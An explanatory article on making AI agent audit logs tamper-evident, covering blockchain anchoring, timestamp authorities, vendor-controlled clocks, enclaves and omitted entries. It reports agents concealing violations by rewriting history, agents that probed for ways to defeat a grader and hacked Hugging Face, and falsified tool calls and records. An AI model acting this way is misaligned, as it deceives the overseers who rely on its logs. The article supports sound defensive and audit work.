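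The 48 microseconds is the total time per event, although the abstract describes it as added time. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds, so the full system adds about 27. The slowest events took about 30 milliseconds because they closed a batch and signed a blockchain transaction. Neither delay matters much for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. Most of the workload was synthetic, but in a replay of 38 events from five real coding-agent runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

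### What anchoring costs

Ethereum is a public blockchain that can run contracts. A layer-2 chain processes transactions separately and posts them to Ethereum in batches, which makes each one much cheaper. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on each:

| Events per batch | Anchors | Time between anchors, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 chain |
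|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures are projections. The researchers sent 100 transactions to a test network, measured how much computation each used, and multiplied this by assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency. The layer-2 figure appears to leave out the separate fee such chains usually charge for posting data to Ethereum, so the real cost may be higher.

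An agent that handles only eight sessions a day would take days to fill a batch of 100 events, so the bank should anchor at fixed time intervals instead. Hourly anchoring requires 8,760 anchors a year, which at the same prices would cost about $60,300 on Ethereum and $20 on a layer-2 chain.

The study did not test any alternatives, such as a timestamp authority. Its analysis recommends a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and suggests that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor. It favours a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

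### The exposure window

The times in the cost table cover only the wait between anchors. An entry's exposure window also includes the time that an anchor takes to become reliable. At its longest, the window is

W = I + D

where I is the interval between anchors and D is the delay between sending an anchor and its confirmation.

Suppose the bank sends its chain head to OpenTimestamps every hour on the hour, and the calendar takes three hours to get it into a block. Five more blocks take 50 minutes, so D is 3 hours 50 minutes and W is 4 hours 50 minutes. The 15:00 head covers the entry of 14:05:47, enters a block at 18:00 and has six confirmations at about 18:50. If the bank rewrites the entry at 16:30 and submits the new version, that version may end up in the same block as the original. After 18:00, a rewrite would work only if the network dropped the block, which is unlikely but is the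 reason for waiting for five more blocks.

Anchoring every five minutes instead of every hour would only shorten this window to 3 hours 55 minutes, because most of it is the wait for Bitcoin. With a timestamp authority that replies within a second, the same change would cut the window from an hour to five minutes.

Brömme recommends batching routine messages and anchoring approvals, data transfers and other high-impact events immediately. This helps if the anchoring service is fast, but an approval sent immediately to OpenTimestamps still waits hours for a block. Brömme also warns that the order of anchors on a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays rather than the order of events. The record therefore needs its own sequence numbers and hash links.

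### Late and missing anchors

A bank that wants more time to rewrite a record can anchor it late. The blockchain shows when an anchor arrived but not when it was due, so the bank has to commit to a schedule beforehand and an outside party has to check that the bank follows it. If an hourly anchor arrives five hours late, the verifier should assume that the bank could have rewritten everything since the previous anchor. The bank should also send anchors when the agent is idle, as CloudTrail does with its hourly digests.

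The bank may blame an outage. Anyone can check whether the blockchain was accepting other people's transactions at that time, but not whether the bank's own connection was down.

Operators must also decide what the agent should do when anchoring fails. Bindschaedler and colleagues let it continue, which lengthens the exposure window until the connection returns. This keeps the service running but leaves the same loophole as Sahir's design, because blocking the connection prevents anchoring. If the agent stops instead, anyone who can interrupt the connection can shut it down, and an honest bank may have to turn customers away because of a fault at another company.

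A compromise is to let the agent keep reading files and answering questions, but make it wait for a timestamp before taking actions that are hard to reverse or need approval, such as raising a credit limit. Waiting hours for Bitcoin before each of these actions isn't practical, but the agent can wait a second or two for a token from a timestamp authority, and try a second authority if the first doesn't respond.

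### Anchoring several versions

A blockchain does not by itself stop the bank from anchoring two versions of an afternoon's log and later presenting whichever one suits it. Todd warns of a similar problem with timestamps in general, using the example of someone who timestamps two conflicting logs of a chat.

Extra versions add almost nothing to the bank's costs. If the bank expects questions about ten approvals and prepares a record for every combination of including or omitting them, it needs 2^10, or 1,024, versions. A single Merkle tree can cover them all, so the bank anchors only one root, and the public sees only that root however many versions there are. Even 20 doubtful approvals, which give about a million versions, add only 20 hashes to each proof.

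The remedy is to allow each agent only one sequence of anchors. Before the agent starts work, the bank tells its auditor or regulator which contract and sender address it will use, and verifiers reject anchors from anywhere else. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each anchor has a batch number. If two anchors have the same number, the first counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour. The bank must therefore choose its version before it knows how the dispute will develop.

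Bindschaedler and colleagues say that blockchain anchoring needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. But they require the operator to publish its contract and address separately, and a verifier needs to know that the operator did so before the run. Otherwise, the operator could maintain two contracts and later declare whichever it preferred.

A single batch could still contain two versions of the same entry at different positions in the tree. A verifier can prevent this by requiring each entry's position to match its sequence number, so each entry has only one possible place.

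### What a forger would have to do

Suppose that on 10 January 2027 the bank decides to replace its record of 10 March 2026. The work depends on what it anchored at the time:

| Defence in March | What the bank needs in January | What it could already have done in March |
|---|---|---|
| None | Access to the file and a few seconds to recompute the hashes | Anything |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's help or its key | Stamped several versions, or rewritten entries before the next stamp |
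| Log that requires 6 of 10 witnesses | Six witnesses willing to sign with a March date | Shown two histories with the help of two dishonest witnesses, or rewritten entries before the next checkpoint |
| Bitcoin | Enough computing power to redo about 44,000 blocks and overtake the network | Anchored several versions, or rewritten entries in the hours before confirmation |

Some recent designs for agent records still belong in the first row. *Bounded Loops* (2026) and *AuditWeave* (2026) both acknowledge that someone who controls the stored file can rebuild the whole chain, and *AuditWeave* leaves outside anchoring for future work. *Mandato* (2026) belongs in the second row because a timestamp authority stamps the roots of its batches.

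Honest witnesses could have unknowingly helped create a split view in March, but none of them will put a March date on a signature made the following January. Backdating would therefore require all six signers to be dishonest.

*Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which proposes a blockchain system for detecting fraud, argues that a blockchain is strictly necessary against an insider who controls all the central infrastructure, because the administrator of an ordinary append-only log could delay or omit entries before recording them. But an operator can do the same before sending entries to a blockchain. Outside witnesses, whom such an insider does not control, make later changes detectable, as a blockchain does.

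A Bitcoin timestamp is by far the hardest of these to forge afterwards, but its longer exposure window gives the bank more time to rewrite an entry before it is anchored. Frequent stamps from two independent authorities are therefore more useful in a dispute about a two-hour difference. Bitcoin better protects records that may matter in ten years, when an authority may have closed or lost control of its key.

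### When audits encourage concealment

An agent may also hide its own misconduct. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of this behavior. In the model, the agent's provider decides how often to audit at random and how large a penalty to build into the agent's objective. The agent chooses whether to break the rules and, if it does, how much effort to spend on concealment, for instance by rewriting its command history.

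In simplified notation, let g be the agent's gain from a violation, c the cost of concealing it, q the chance that an audit still finds the evidence, and S the penalty. A violation does not pay if the probability of an audit, p, satisfies

p ≥ (g − c) / (q × S)

for every way of concealing it.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 100 if caught. An audit finds an open violation 80% of the time. Concealment lowers the agent's payoff by 4 and cuts the detection rate to 10%. If the provider audits 5% of runs, an open violation is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent and a concealed one is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so the agent breaks the rules openly and is caught 4% of the time. If the provider audits 20% of runs, the values become −6 and 4, so the agent conceals the violation and is caught only 2% of the time, half as often as before despite four times as many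 audits.

Auditing 60% of runs would deter this agent, as would auditing 6% with a penalty ten times as large. But if the agent can erase all the evidence and doing so lowers its payoff by 4, then q is zero and it still gains 6, no matter how often the provider audits or how large the penalty is.

Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the provider will audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Anchoring helps with the first condition, because an agent can't secretly change an entry after it is anchored. For the second condition, the provider could anchor every run and then pick which to audit using a random value published after the anchors.

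They apply the model to the 2026 OpenAI incident. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. This fits the model but is only one incident. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, stresses that the result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also models how safety penalties can select for concealed misbehaviour.

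A dishonest operator may respond similarly. If frequent anchors make it hard to rewrite the record later, the bank has more reason to enter a false approval at the time.

### Guessable hashes and deletion

An outsider can't feasibly reverse a hash, but can guess the original, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Suppose the bank publishes the hash of a short approval that contains only a time, a customer number and a limit. The 86,400 seconds in the day, 10,000 customer numbers and 100 plausible limits give about 86 billion possible approvals. One modern graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it could try them all within about a minute.

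The root of a large batch is much safer because an outsider would have to guess every entry in it. But an inclusion proof contains the hash of a neighbouring entry. If the bank gives customer 4471 a proof for his own approval, he could use that hash to guess another customer's approval.

Adding a long random number, or nonce, to each entry before hashing prevents this, since nobody can guess it. Fassbender's batch format includes a nonce. The bank has to store the nonce with the entry, because a verifier needs both to recompute the hash.

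The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event with a separate key, so the bank can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the record also contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so anyone who has that hash can guess the content and check the guess by hashing it. Short entries therefore need a nonce in this hash too.

Data protection law may oblige the bank to delete a customer's data, but nobody can delete anything from a public blockchain. Brömme therefore recommends keeping prompts, personal data and transcripts in the company's own storage and anchoring only hashes. *Mandato* also stores hashes instead of sensitive values to reduce the personal data it keeps under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the bank deletes an entry, its nonce and all copies, the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the content.

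Deleting an encryption key can have the same effect, but only if the bank can't derive the key again. The Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, so deleting only the event's key is not enough. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the bank must destroy or replace the batch key. The batch key comes from a master secret, so the bank would presumably have to replace that too and re-encrypt the events it wants to keep. The researchers leave open whether deleting keys satisfies the GDPR, which may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining metadata still point to a person.

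Deletion also gives a dishonest bank an excuse for a missing approval. The anchored hash shows that an entry existed but not what it contained. The bank should therefore record each deletion, with its reason, as a new entry in the same chain. A verifier can then see whether the bank deleted the approval on a routine schedule or a week after the customer complained.

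## When the vendor controls the clock, the keys or the log

A bank that rents its agent from a vendor may have reason to doubt the record. Suppose the vendor hosts the harness, sets its clock, and signs and stores the entries. The harness raised customer 4471's limit at 14:05:49 without waiting for the supervisor, who approved the change only at 16:30. The fault is the vendor's, so the vendor would benefit from a record that puts the approval at 14:05:47. The bank is now the verifier and needs to know which of the vendor's powers would allow it to backdate the approval.

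### The clock and the signing key

The vendor could set back the machine's clock, but this would change the timestamps for every customer on that machine, and one of them might notice. The vendor would attract less attention by changing the harness to write false times for this bank alone. Timestamps that the vendor can't edit may expose either method. For instance, the bank's own email system may show that the supervisor first asked about the change at 16:20.

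The bank can avoid depending on such luck if the harness sends each new chain head, which is only 32 bytes, to a bank server that records when it arrives. If a head arrives every five minutes, the vendor can't backdate the approval by more than about five minutes without the bank noticing.

A hardware security module is a device that signs data without releasing the signing key, which stops thieves from copying the key. The vendor can still use the device to backdate records, for example by having it sign a record in January that is dated the previous March.

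The vendor's signature can still help the bank. Suppose the vendor signs each head, together with the session's name and the number of entries, before sending it. If the vendor later produces a different signed head for the same session and number of entries, the two signatures prove that it changed the record. Without a signature on the first head, the vendor could claim that the bank made it up.

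### An in-house timestamp authority

The bank's note of when a head arrived may satisfy the bank but not a court, which could suspect the bank of changing the note. The vendor may therefore offer timestamp tokens too. If the vendor runs the timestamp authority itself, the tokens can follow RFC 3161 exactly and pass every check, but the vendor holds the signing key and sets the clock. In January it could stamp a new record with a date from the previous March.

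Other customers' tokens might reveal a backdated one. If the authority numbers its tokens in order, a token dated 10 March should have a serial number between those that other customers received just before and after. But the standard requires only that the numbers differ, and a vendor could skip some and use them later for backdated tokens.

The certificate that accompanies a token names the organisation behind the authority, so the bank can usually tell who owns it, although it may not recognise the name of a vendor's subsidiary. If the vendor owns the authority, it may only have to change one web address in the harness's settings to switch to an unrelated one, because the protocol is standard.

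### A log without outside witnesses

A vendor may call its log append-only because its software has no command for editing entries. The vendor can still replace the software, rebuild the log from the beginning, or show different customers different versions of the log.

Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record runs inside an agent and writes a hash-chained log, but it has the same limit. A party that holds the whole chain can delete an embarrassing day and seal the chain again, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record*. To prevent this, a witness outside the operator's control periodically stores the number of records and the newest hash. The vendor can't fill this role itself, because a witness it controls proves nothing to a customer.

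Kuan plans to fund his work by running a witness service. The vendors whose logs it watches would presumably pay for it, much as companies pay their own auditors. The bank could avoid this conflict of interest by storing the two numbers itself, or by using a witness that it pays.

### What the vendor submits, and when

The vendor can also send the bank's chain head late and blame the network, as an operator can when its own anchors are late. The bank can't easily check this excuse alone, but it can ask the vendor's other customers whether their heads from the same service arrived on time during the same period. If they did, the vendor has to explain why the outage affected only this bank. The bank should also set an alarm for late heads, because a gap discovered long afterward will be hard to investigate.

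The bank can obtain the timestamps for approvals itself. The supervisor presses the button on a page that the bank runs, and the bank's server gets a timestamp for the approval before passing it to the harness. If the bank accepts no approval without this timestamp, the vendor can't fabricate a backdated one. This takes little work because the bank changes only the approval page and can leave the rest of the record with the vendor.

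### The checking program

The vendor may also supply the program that checks the record. If the check runs on the vendor's website, the bank sees only a message that the record is valid, and the vendor decides when that message appears. A program that the bank runs itself may still skip an important test. Sasana's checker didn't verify the timestamp authority's signature, and journald's failed to detect seals made with the wrong key, although neither developer meant to deceive anyone.

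The bank can expose such gaps by giving the checker a record the bank knows is false. A public format that lets other people write their own checkers is a more lasting solution. Anyone can check a halo-record log without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. Kuan still controls its format, but the package is only about 5,300 lines of Python, so a security team can read all of it.

### Enclaves and the host's clock

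Vendors can also run the harness on hardware designed to keep them out. A trusted execution environment protects a running program from the machine's administrator, usually by encrypting its memory. It can be an enclave, which holds a single program, or a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system. The hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, calls this technology the most powerful tool in its audit logging and attestation category.

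If the attested harness creates its signing key inside an enclave, the vendor can't take the key and sign a new record with another program. To backdate a record, the vendor would have to run the genuine harness again and give it a false time. Whether that works depends on where the harness gets the time.

Intel's SGX enclaves get the time from outside the protected area. According to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025), an enclave on first-generation hardware must ask the operating system to read the processor's tick counter, and the operating system can change the answer. Newer enclaves read the counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt them for any length of time, and a hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can shift the counter or change its apparent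 speed. Intel's trusted-time function has been obsolete since 2020. Intel states that SGX's interfaces currently provide no trusted time on a Linux server, and that some cloud companies use a remote time source instead.

A remote source alone is not enough, because its replies pass through the vendor's machine. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, points out that the enclave reaches both the timers and the network through the untrusted operating system. Suppose the enclave asks a time server for the time to set its clock, and the server signs a reply with 14:05:47. The vendor can't forge the reply but can delay it until 16:30. If the enclave then takes 14:05:47 as the current time, it will backdate the supervisor's late approval.

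The harness could instead request a fresh signed time after each approval arrives and include the approval's hash in the request. No reply could then be older than the approval. But this is an outside timestamp, which works equally well without an enclave.

### Attempts to give enclaves a reliable clock

One research design, T3E, takes the time from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip on the same machine. The enclave may use each reading only a limited number of times, so if the vendor holds back new readings, the program stalls and its users may notice. But an attacker who owns the chip can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% too fast or too slow. At the slow extreme, a correctly set clock would fall 2 hours 24 minutes behind in about seven and a half hours, enough for an approval at 16:30 to be recorded as 14:05:47.

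*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposed a group of enclaves on several machines that share the time with one another and consult a remote server when necessary. Its code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version and attacked it. An enclave measures its counter's speed by asking the server to reply after different waits and counting the ticks in between. On the test machine, the counter made about 2.9 billion ticks a second. If the host adds a tenth of a second only to replies that should take one second, the enclave counts 3.19 billion ticks as a second, and its clock runs 9% slow. After a day without correction, the clock would be more than two hours behind.

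When Triad's enclaves compare times, each adopts the latest time it receives. This usually corrects a slow clock, but it also makes all the enclaves follow the fastest one. In the experiments, one compromised machine could set the honest machines' clocks far ahead. Log entries would then be dated too late, which could help a company pretend it learned of an incident later than it did.

A follow-up paper, *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), lets enclaves compare clocks but not copy each other's time. An enclave whose clock disagrees with the time server or with too many others stops issuing timestamps. The guarantee holds as long as attackers control fewer than half of the machines, so it doesn't cover a vendor that runs all of them. The design would suit an agent better if several companies each ran one machine.

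### What current hardware offers

Confidential virtual machines have better clocks. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two main systems for ordinary servers, both offer a tick counter that the hypervisor can't secretly alter. In AMD's version, called Secure TSC, the virtual machine gets the counter's settings through messages from a security processor on the chip. The Linux kernel's *x86/sev* code encrypts these messages, so the hypervisor can only pass them on. Dadhania (2023), an AMD engineer, wrote in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* that the aim was to prevent a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or absurdly fast.

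A tick counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the date. Intel's security specification for Linux on TDX therefore recommends getting the date from a remote, authenticated time server. Without one, Linux reads a clock that its developers have not yet secured against a hostile host. With KVM, a widely used hypervisor, Linux also defaults to a clock that the host controls, unless the operator turns that clock off with the setting "no-kvmclock". The attestation covers this setting, so the bank can check it.

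Linux developers are reducing reliance on such settings. In July 2026, Christopherson submitted *x86/paravirt*, a patch that keeps a host-supplied clock from replacing a trusted counter. The patch covers only the kernel's internal scheduling clock, and he gives speed as a more important reason for it than the risk of attack.

With a trustworthy counter, the harness can measure how long the time server took to answer and reject a reply that took more than a second, so a vendor gains nothing by holding a reply back for two hours. The bank can put considerable trust in the dates from such a machine if someone other than the vendor runs the time server and the bank has read the attested code. The bank also needs to check that the vendor's record came from that machine, for example by confirming that the attestation covers the signing key.

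Physical access is a remaining weakness. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, notes that it does not protect against attacks by someone with specialised equipment and physical access to the running machine. A vendor has that access if it runs its own data centre rather than renting from a cloud company. The vendor can also delay an entry, even if it can't misdate it, because the hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs. The hardware does not correct faults in the harness either.

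Users of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves must assume the hypervisor is honest, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), but Amazon runs the hypervisor, not the vendor that rents the machine. An enclave can ask the hypervisor for a signed attestation document, which AWS says includes its creation time in UTC. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* lists the same field for documents from its ordinary virtual servers. If the harness includes its chain head in the request, the document serves as a timestamp from Amazon. This would not help a customer whose agent comes from Amazon, because Amazon would then be dating its own record.

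The clock inside a Nitro enclave is less reliable than the time in the attestation document. *How we built Enclaves*, by the security company Evervault, reports that clocks drifted within a day of launch and that the company corrected them by regularly asking the host for the time. This is sensible for a company that trusts its own host, but a vendor that did the same would regain control of the clock.

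### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders can depend heavily on a vendor's records even when the vendor cooperates. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive had to ask OpenAI publicly for the agents' traces (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*). OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they received and how they checked it. The researchers took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

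OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on data its staff extracted for them.

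They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Each had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no times, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time during its work, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a dated reply from a web server. For an action that was step k of n between two such moments, t(1) and t(2), they estimated

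t = t(1) + (k/n) × (t(2) − t(1)).

Suppose an agent learned that it was 10:00 and, 40 steps later, that it was 10:10. The formula puts step 10 at 10:02:30. But if one of the first ten steps took eight minutes and the others took a few seconds each, the true time of step 10 was about 10:08:30.

To measure such errors, the researchers hid known times one at a time and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tended to cluster, and estimates are easiest there. The researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had found in the transcript were right to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

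This is good evidence that the reconstruction matches OpenAI's records in most places, but weaker evidence that the records are accurate, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the 20 exact times. The researchers had some outside support, since many of the times in the transcripts came from web servers, and Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents on 13 July agrees with the transcripts. Nothing suggests that OpenAI backdated anything.

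The selection of data mattered more than the clock. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI checked and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test this set, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for which agents had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

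OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. Some transcripts contained tool calls the agents had falsified. The researchers could compare the transcripts with the message board, but they had no earlier hash to confirm that neither had changed.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed earlier messages, but they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outside authority a hash of the board on the night of 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether anything written by then had changed. A daily hash and count of all the transcripts would have allowed a similar check on them. This would also have helped OpenAI, which could have offered proof as well as its word.

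The transcripts were so long that the researchers also relied on the vendor's own model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents they were investigating. They caught it making mistakes, and although they noticed no lies, they were not confident that they would have detected one. Using another company's model would have removed this dependence on the vendor, though probably not the mistakes.

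### When the vendor's clock is good enough

For much everyday work, the vendor's own dates are the best ones available. They cost nothing extra, and they don't fail when an outside service does. They are also more precise than an hourly outside stamp, which shows only the hour in which an entry was made. The usual protocol for setting computer clocks over a network tolerates a drift of 15 millionths of a second per second, or about 1.3 seconds a day, and regular corrections keep the error much smaller.

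A developer who wants to know why a tool call took 40 seconds needs precise times from a single clock and has no reason to distrust them. The investigators at OpenAI were in a similar position for much of their work. They wanted to know which agent acted first, so exact times from OpenAI's servers for every action would have helped them more than hourly timestamps.

An honest vendor's dates are true without a stamp, but once somebody doubts them, it is too late to add one. The vendor can keep precise times in the entries and still have the chain head stamped regularly. One stamp can cover all of the vendor's customers, so the extra cost per customer is tiny.

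### Testing an "immutable" log

Kuan's test for any record format is whether anyone besides the vendor can verify it. He told Zorz that vendors adopt such logs because it "closes deals", so a customer probably has the most influence before signing the contract. A bank that hears the word "immutable" in a sales meeting could ask for the following trial:

1. The vendor names the outside party that receives its chain heads and says how often it sends them. The bank gets that party's public key from the party itself.
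2. The bank runs a harmless session with one approval and notes the time on its own clock.
3. When the next stamp or checkpoint is due, the bank fetches it directly from the outside party and notes when it became available.
4. A day later, the vendor's administrators try to move the approval back by two hours, using every right they have. They may rebuild the chain and sign it again.
5. The bank checks the original and the altered record with a program that the vendor didn't write, on a computer that can't reach the vendor's systems.

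The original should pass and the altered record should fail. If both pass, the vendor's staff can backdate entries, and "immutable" probably means only that customers can't edit them. If the bank can't carry out step 5 without the vendor's software or servers, it would need the vendor's help in a dispute with the vendor.

A vendor that refuses step 4 may have a good reason, such as a rule against altering live systems. It can use a test account instead, if the account uses the same software and anchoring as the real service.

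The bank can also use the trial to measure the exposure window, which is the time between the approval in step 2 and the confirmed stamp in step 3. An entry made just after a stamp may have to wait longer for the next one. If the window is long enough to hide a late approval, the bank should ask for an immediate stamp on every approval.

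## Omitted and false entries that carry a correct date

A log can pass every test for backdating and still be false or incomplete. Suppose the bank's agent raises customer 4471's limit with the supervisor's approval, then raises customer 5120's limit without approval. The harness writes entries only for customer 4471. A timestamp authority stamps the chain head a second later, the bank adds it to a transparency log, and six witnesses cosign the checkpoint. The authority, the log and the witnesses all work correctly, but they receive only hashes, so they can't detect that the record omits the unapproved increase, which an auditor would most want to know about.

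### Why a stamped log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories with the same log. In one, the agent changed only customer 4471's limit, with approval. In the other, it also changed customer 5120's limit and didn't log that change. The auditor receives the same entries, signatures and outside stamps in both cases, so any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict. Such a rule can never safely conclude that a supervisor approved every change. To conclude that, the auditor needs a record that someone else wrote and that would have shown the second change.

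Refuting such a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail gateway's log and the agent's own log both show an email to a press address, but the complete log of the server that issues approvals contains no approval for it. That one email is enough to refute the claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval and know that no email can bypass the gateway.

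The gateway also recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. Zhao calls the fourth email "undecidable" because a person may have used the same account, and recommends naming the record that would show who sent it.

An entry can also leave out too much detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in the record and whether the record keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that shows a database call without its arguments records that the call happened, but not enough to reconstruct it.

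### Gaps that nobody planned

An audit log can omit information even when its operator is honest. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's files, could summarise a file without leaving the usual trace in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. Korman found the fault by accident, so it had probably affected other companies' logs too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the gap more narrowly, as an audit event that lacked the file's name. Microsoft fixed the fault in August but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Hourly timestamps would not have helped a customer find the missing information.

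A crash can also remove entries without breaking the hash chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run and adds the decision to a hash chain. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs erased the entries for seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest.

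The normal version saves each decision before answering and returns an error if it can't. In 70 runs with injected faults and 155,946 requests, it never returned a decision that was missing from the chain. Saving first slowed it down, and one customer could get only about 58 decisions a second on the test laptop. The chain also contained 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor therefore can't treat a recorded permission as proof that the action took place.

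### Sixteen frameworks and 28 falsified runs

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Hearsay* whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the harness's record of it. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove what it did.

The study first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, in one case with its own checksum. The other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked some of the study's other judgements but not these. The study left out products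 without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Next, they gave the coding harness aider a hash chain and made it falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider wrote.

Unmodified SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, failed to record some tool calls. It accepts one call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing: 21 because the model had sent several at once, 14 because SWE-agent did not accept one of their arguments, and two for unknown reasons. SWE-agent did not run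 the calls it rejected, so most of the missing calls were attempts rather than completed actions. They would still matter to an investigator who wanted to know what an agent had tried to do.

### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five coding harnesses on 14 software repair tasks, twice each, and gave the records to models from three companies. The models named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of the runs, so the records were useful.

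The researchers then took 115 records and made a copy of each with one message, tool call or output removed, changed or added. Readers saw the original and the copy in separate sessions, and 20 human annotators also took part:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

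Claude was the most useful reader because Gemini, which caught more alterations, also flagged two in five clean records. Even Claude's flags would be hard to act on where forgery is rare, because if one record in twenty had been altered, about two-thirds of the records it flagged would be clean.

The researchers kept fixing their forging script until a Claude model shown both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to chance. Readers would presumably catch clumsier forgeries more often.

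Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a reply missing. DeepSeek doubted 11 of 14 honest records but only 8 of 14 with a reply missing. A stronger model may notice more edits, but it can't detect a missing message if the remaining text contains no sign of it.

The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The share they marked this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high.

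### A second recorder

The remedy is a second recorder, a separate process that keeps its own account of the run outside the harness's control. It relies on the fact that every harness must call a model and act on its surroundings. In the version that Dai and colleagues built, it works like this:

1. The harness can reach the model only through a proxy, a program that passes messages on and keeps a copy of every request and reply.
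2. On the machine where the agent works, another process logs each program that starts, each file that changes and, in later versions, whether each program ended with an error.
3. Both accounts go into a ledger, a hash-chained database table that accepts new rows but no edits. A public service timestamps the newest row.
4. A further process copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, which exposes any later edit.
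5. After the run, a checking program compares the ledger with the record in both directions. If a message is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness left it out. If it is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it.

In the bank's case, the proxy would have a copy of the model's call to change customer 5120's limit, so the comparison would reveal the missing entry. The supervisor's approval may not pass through either point, so the bank would also need an independent record from the page where she presses the button.

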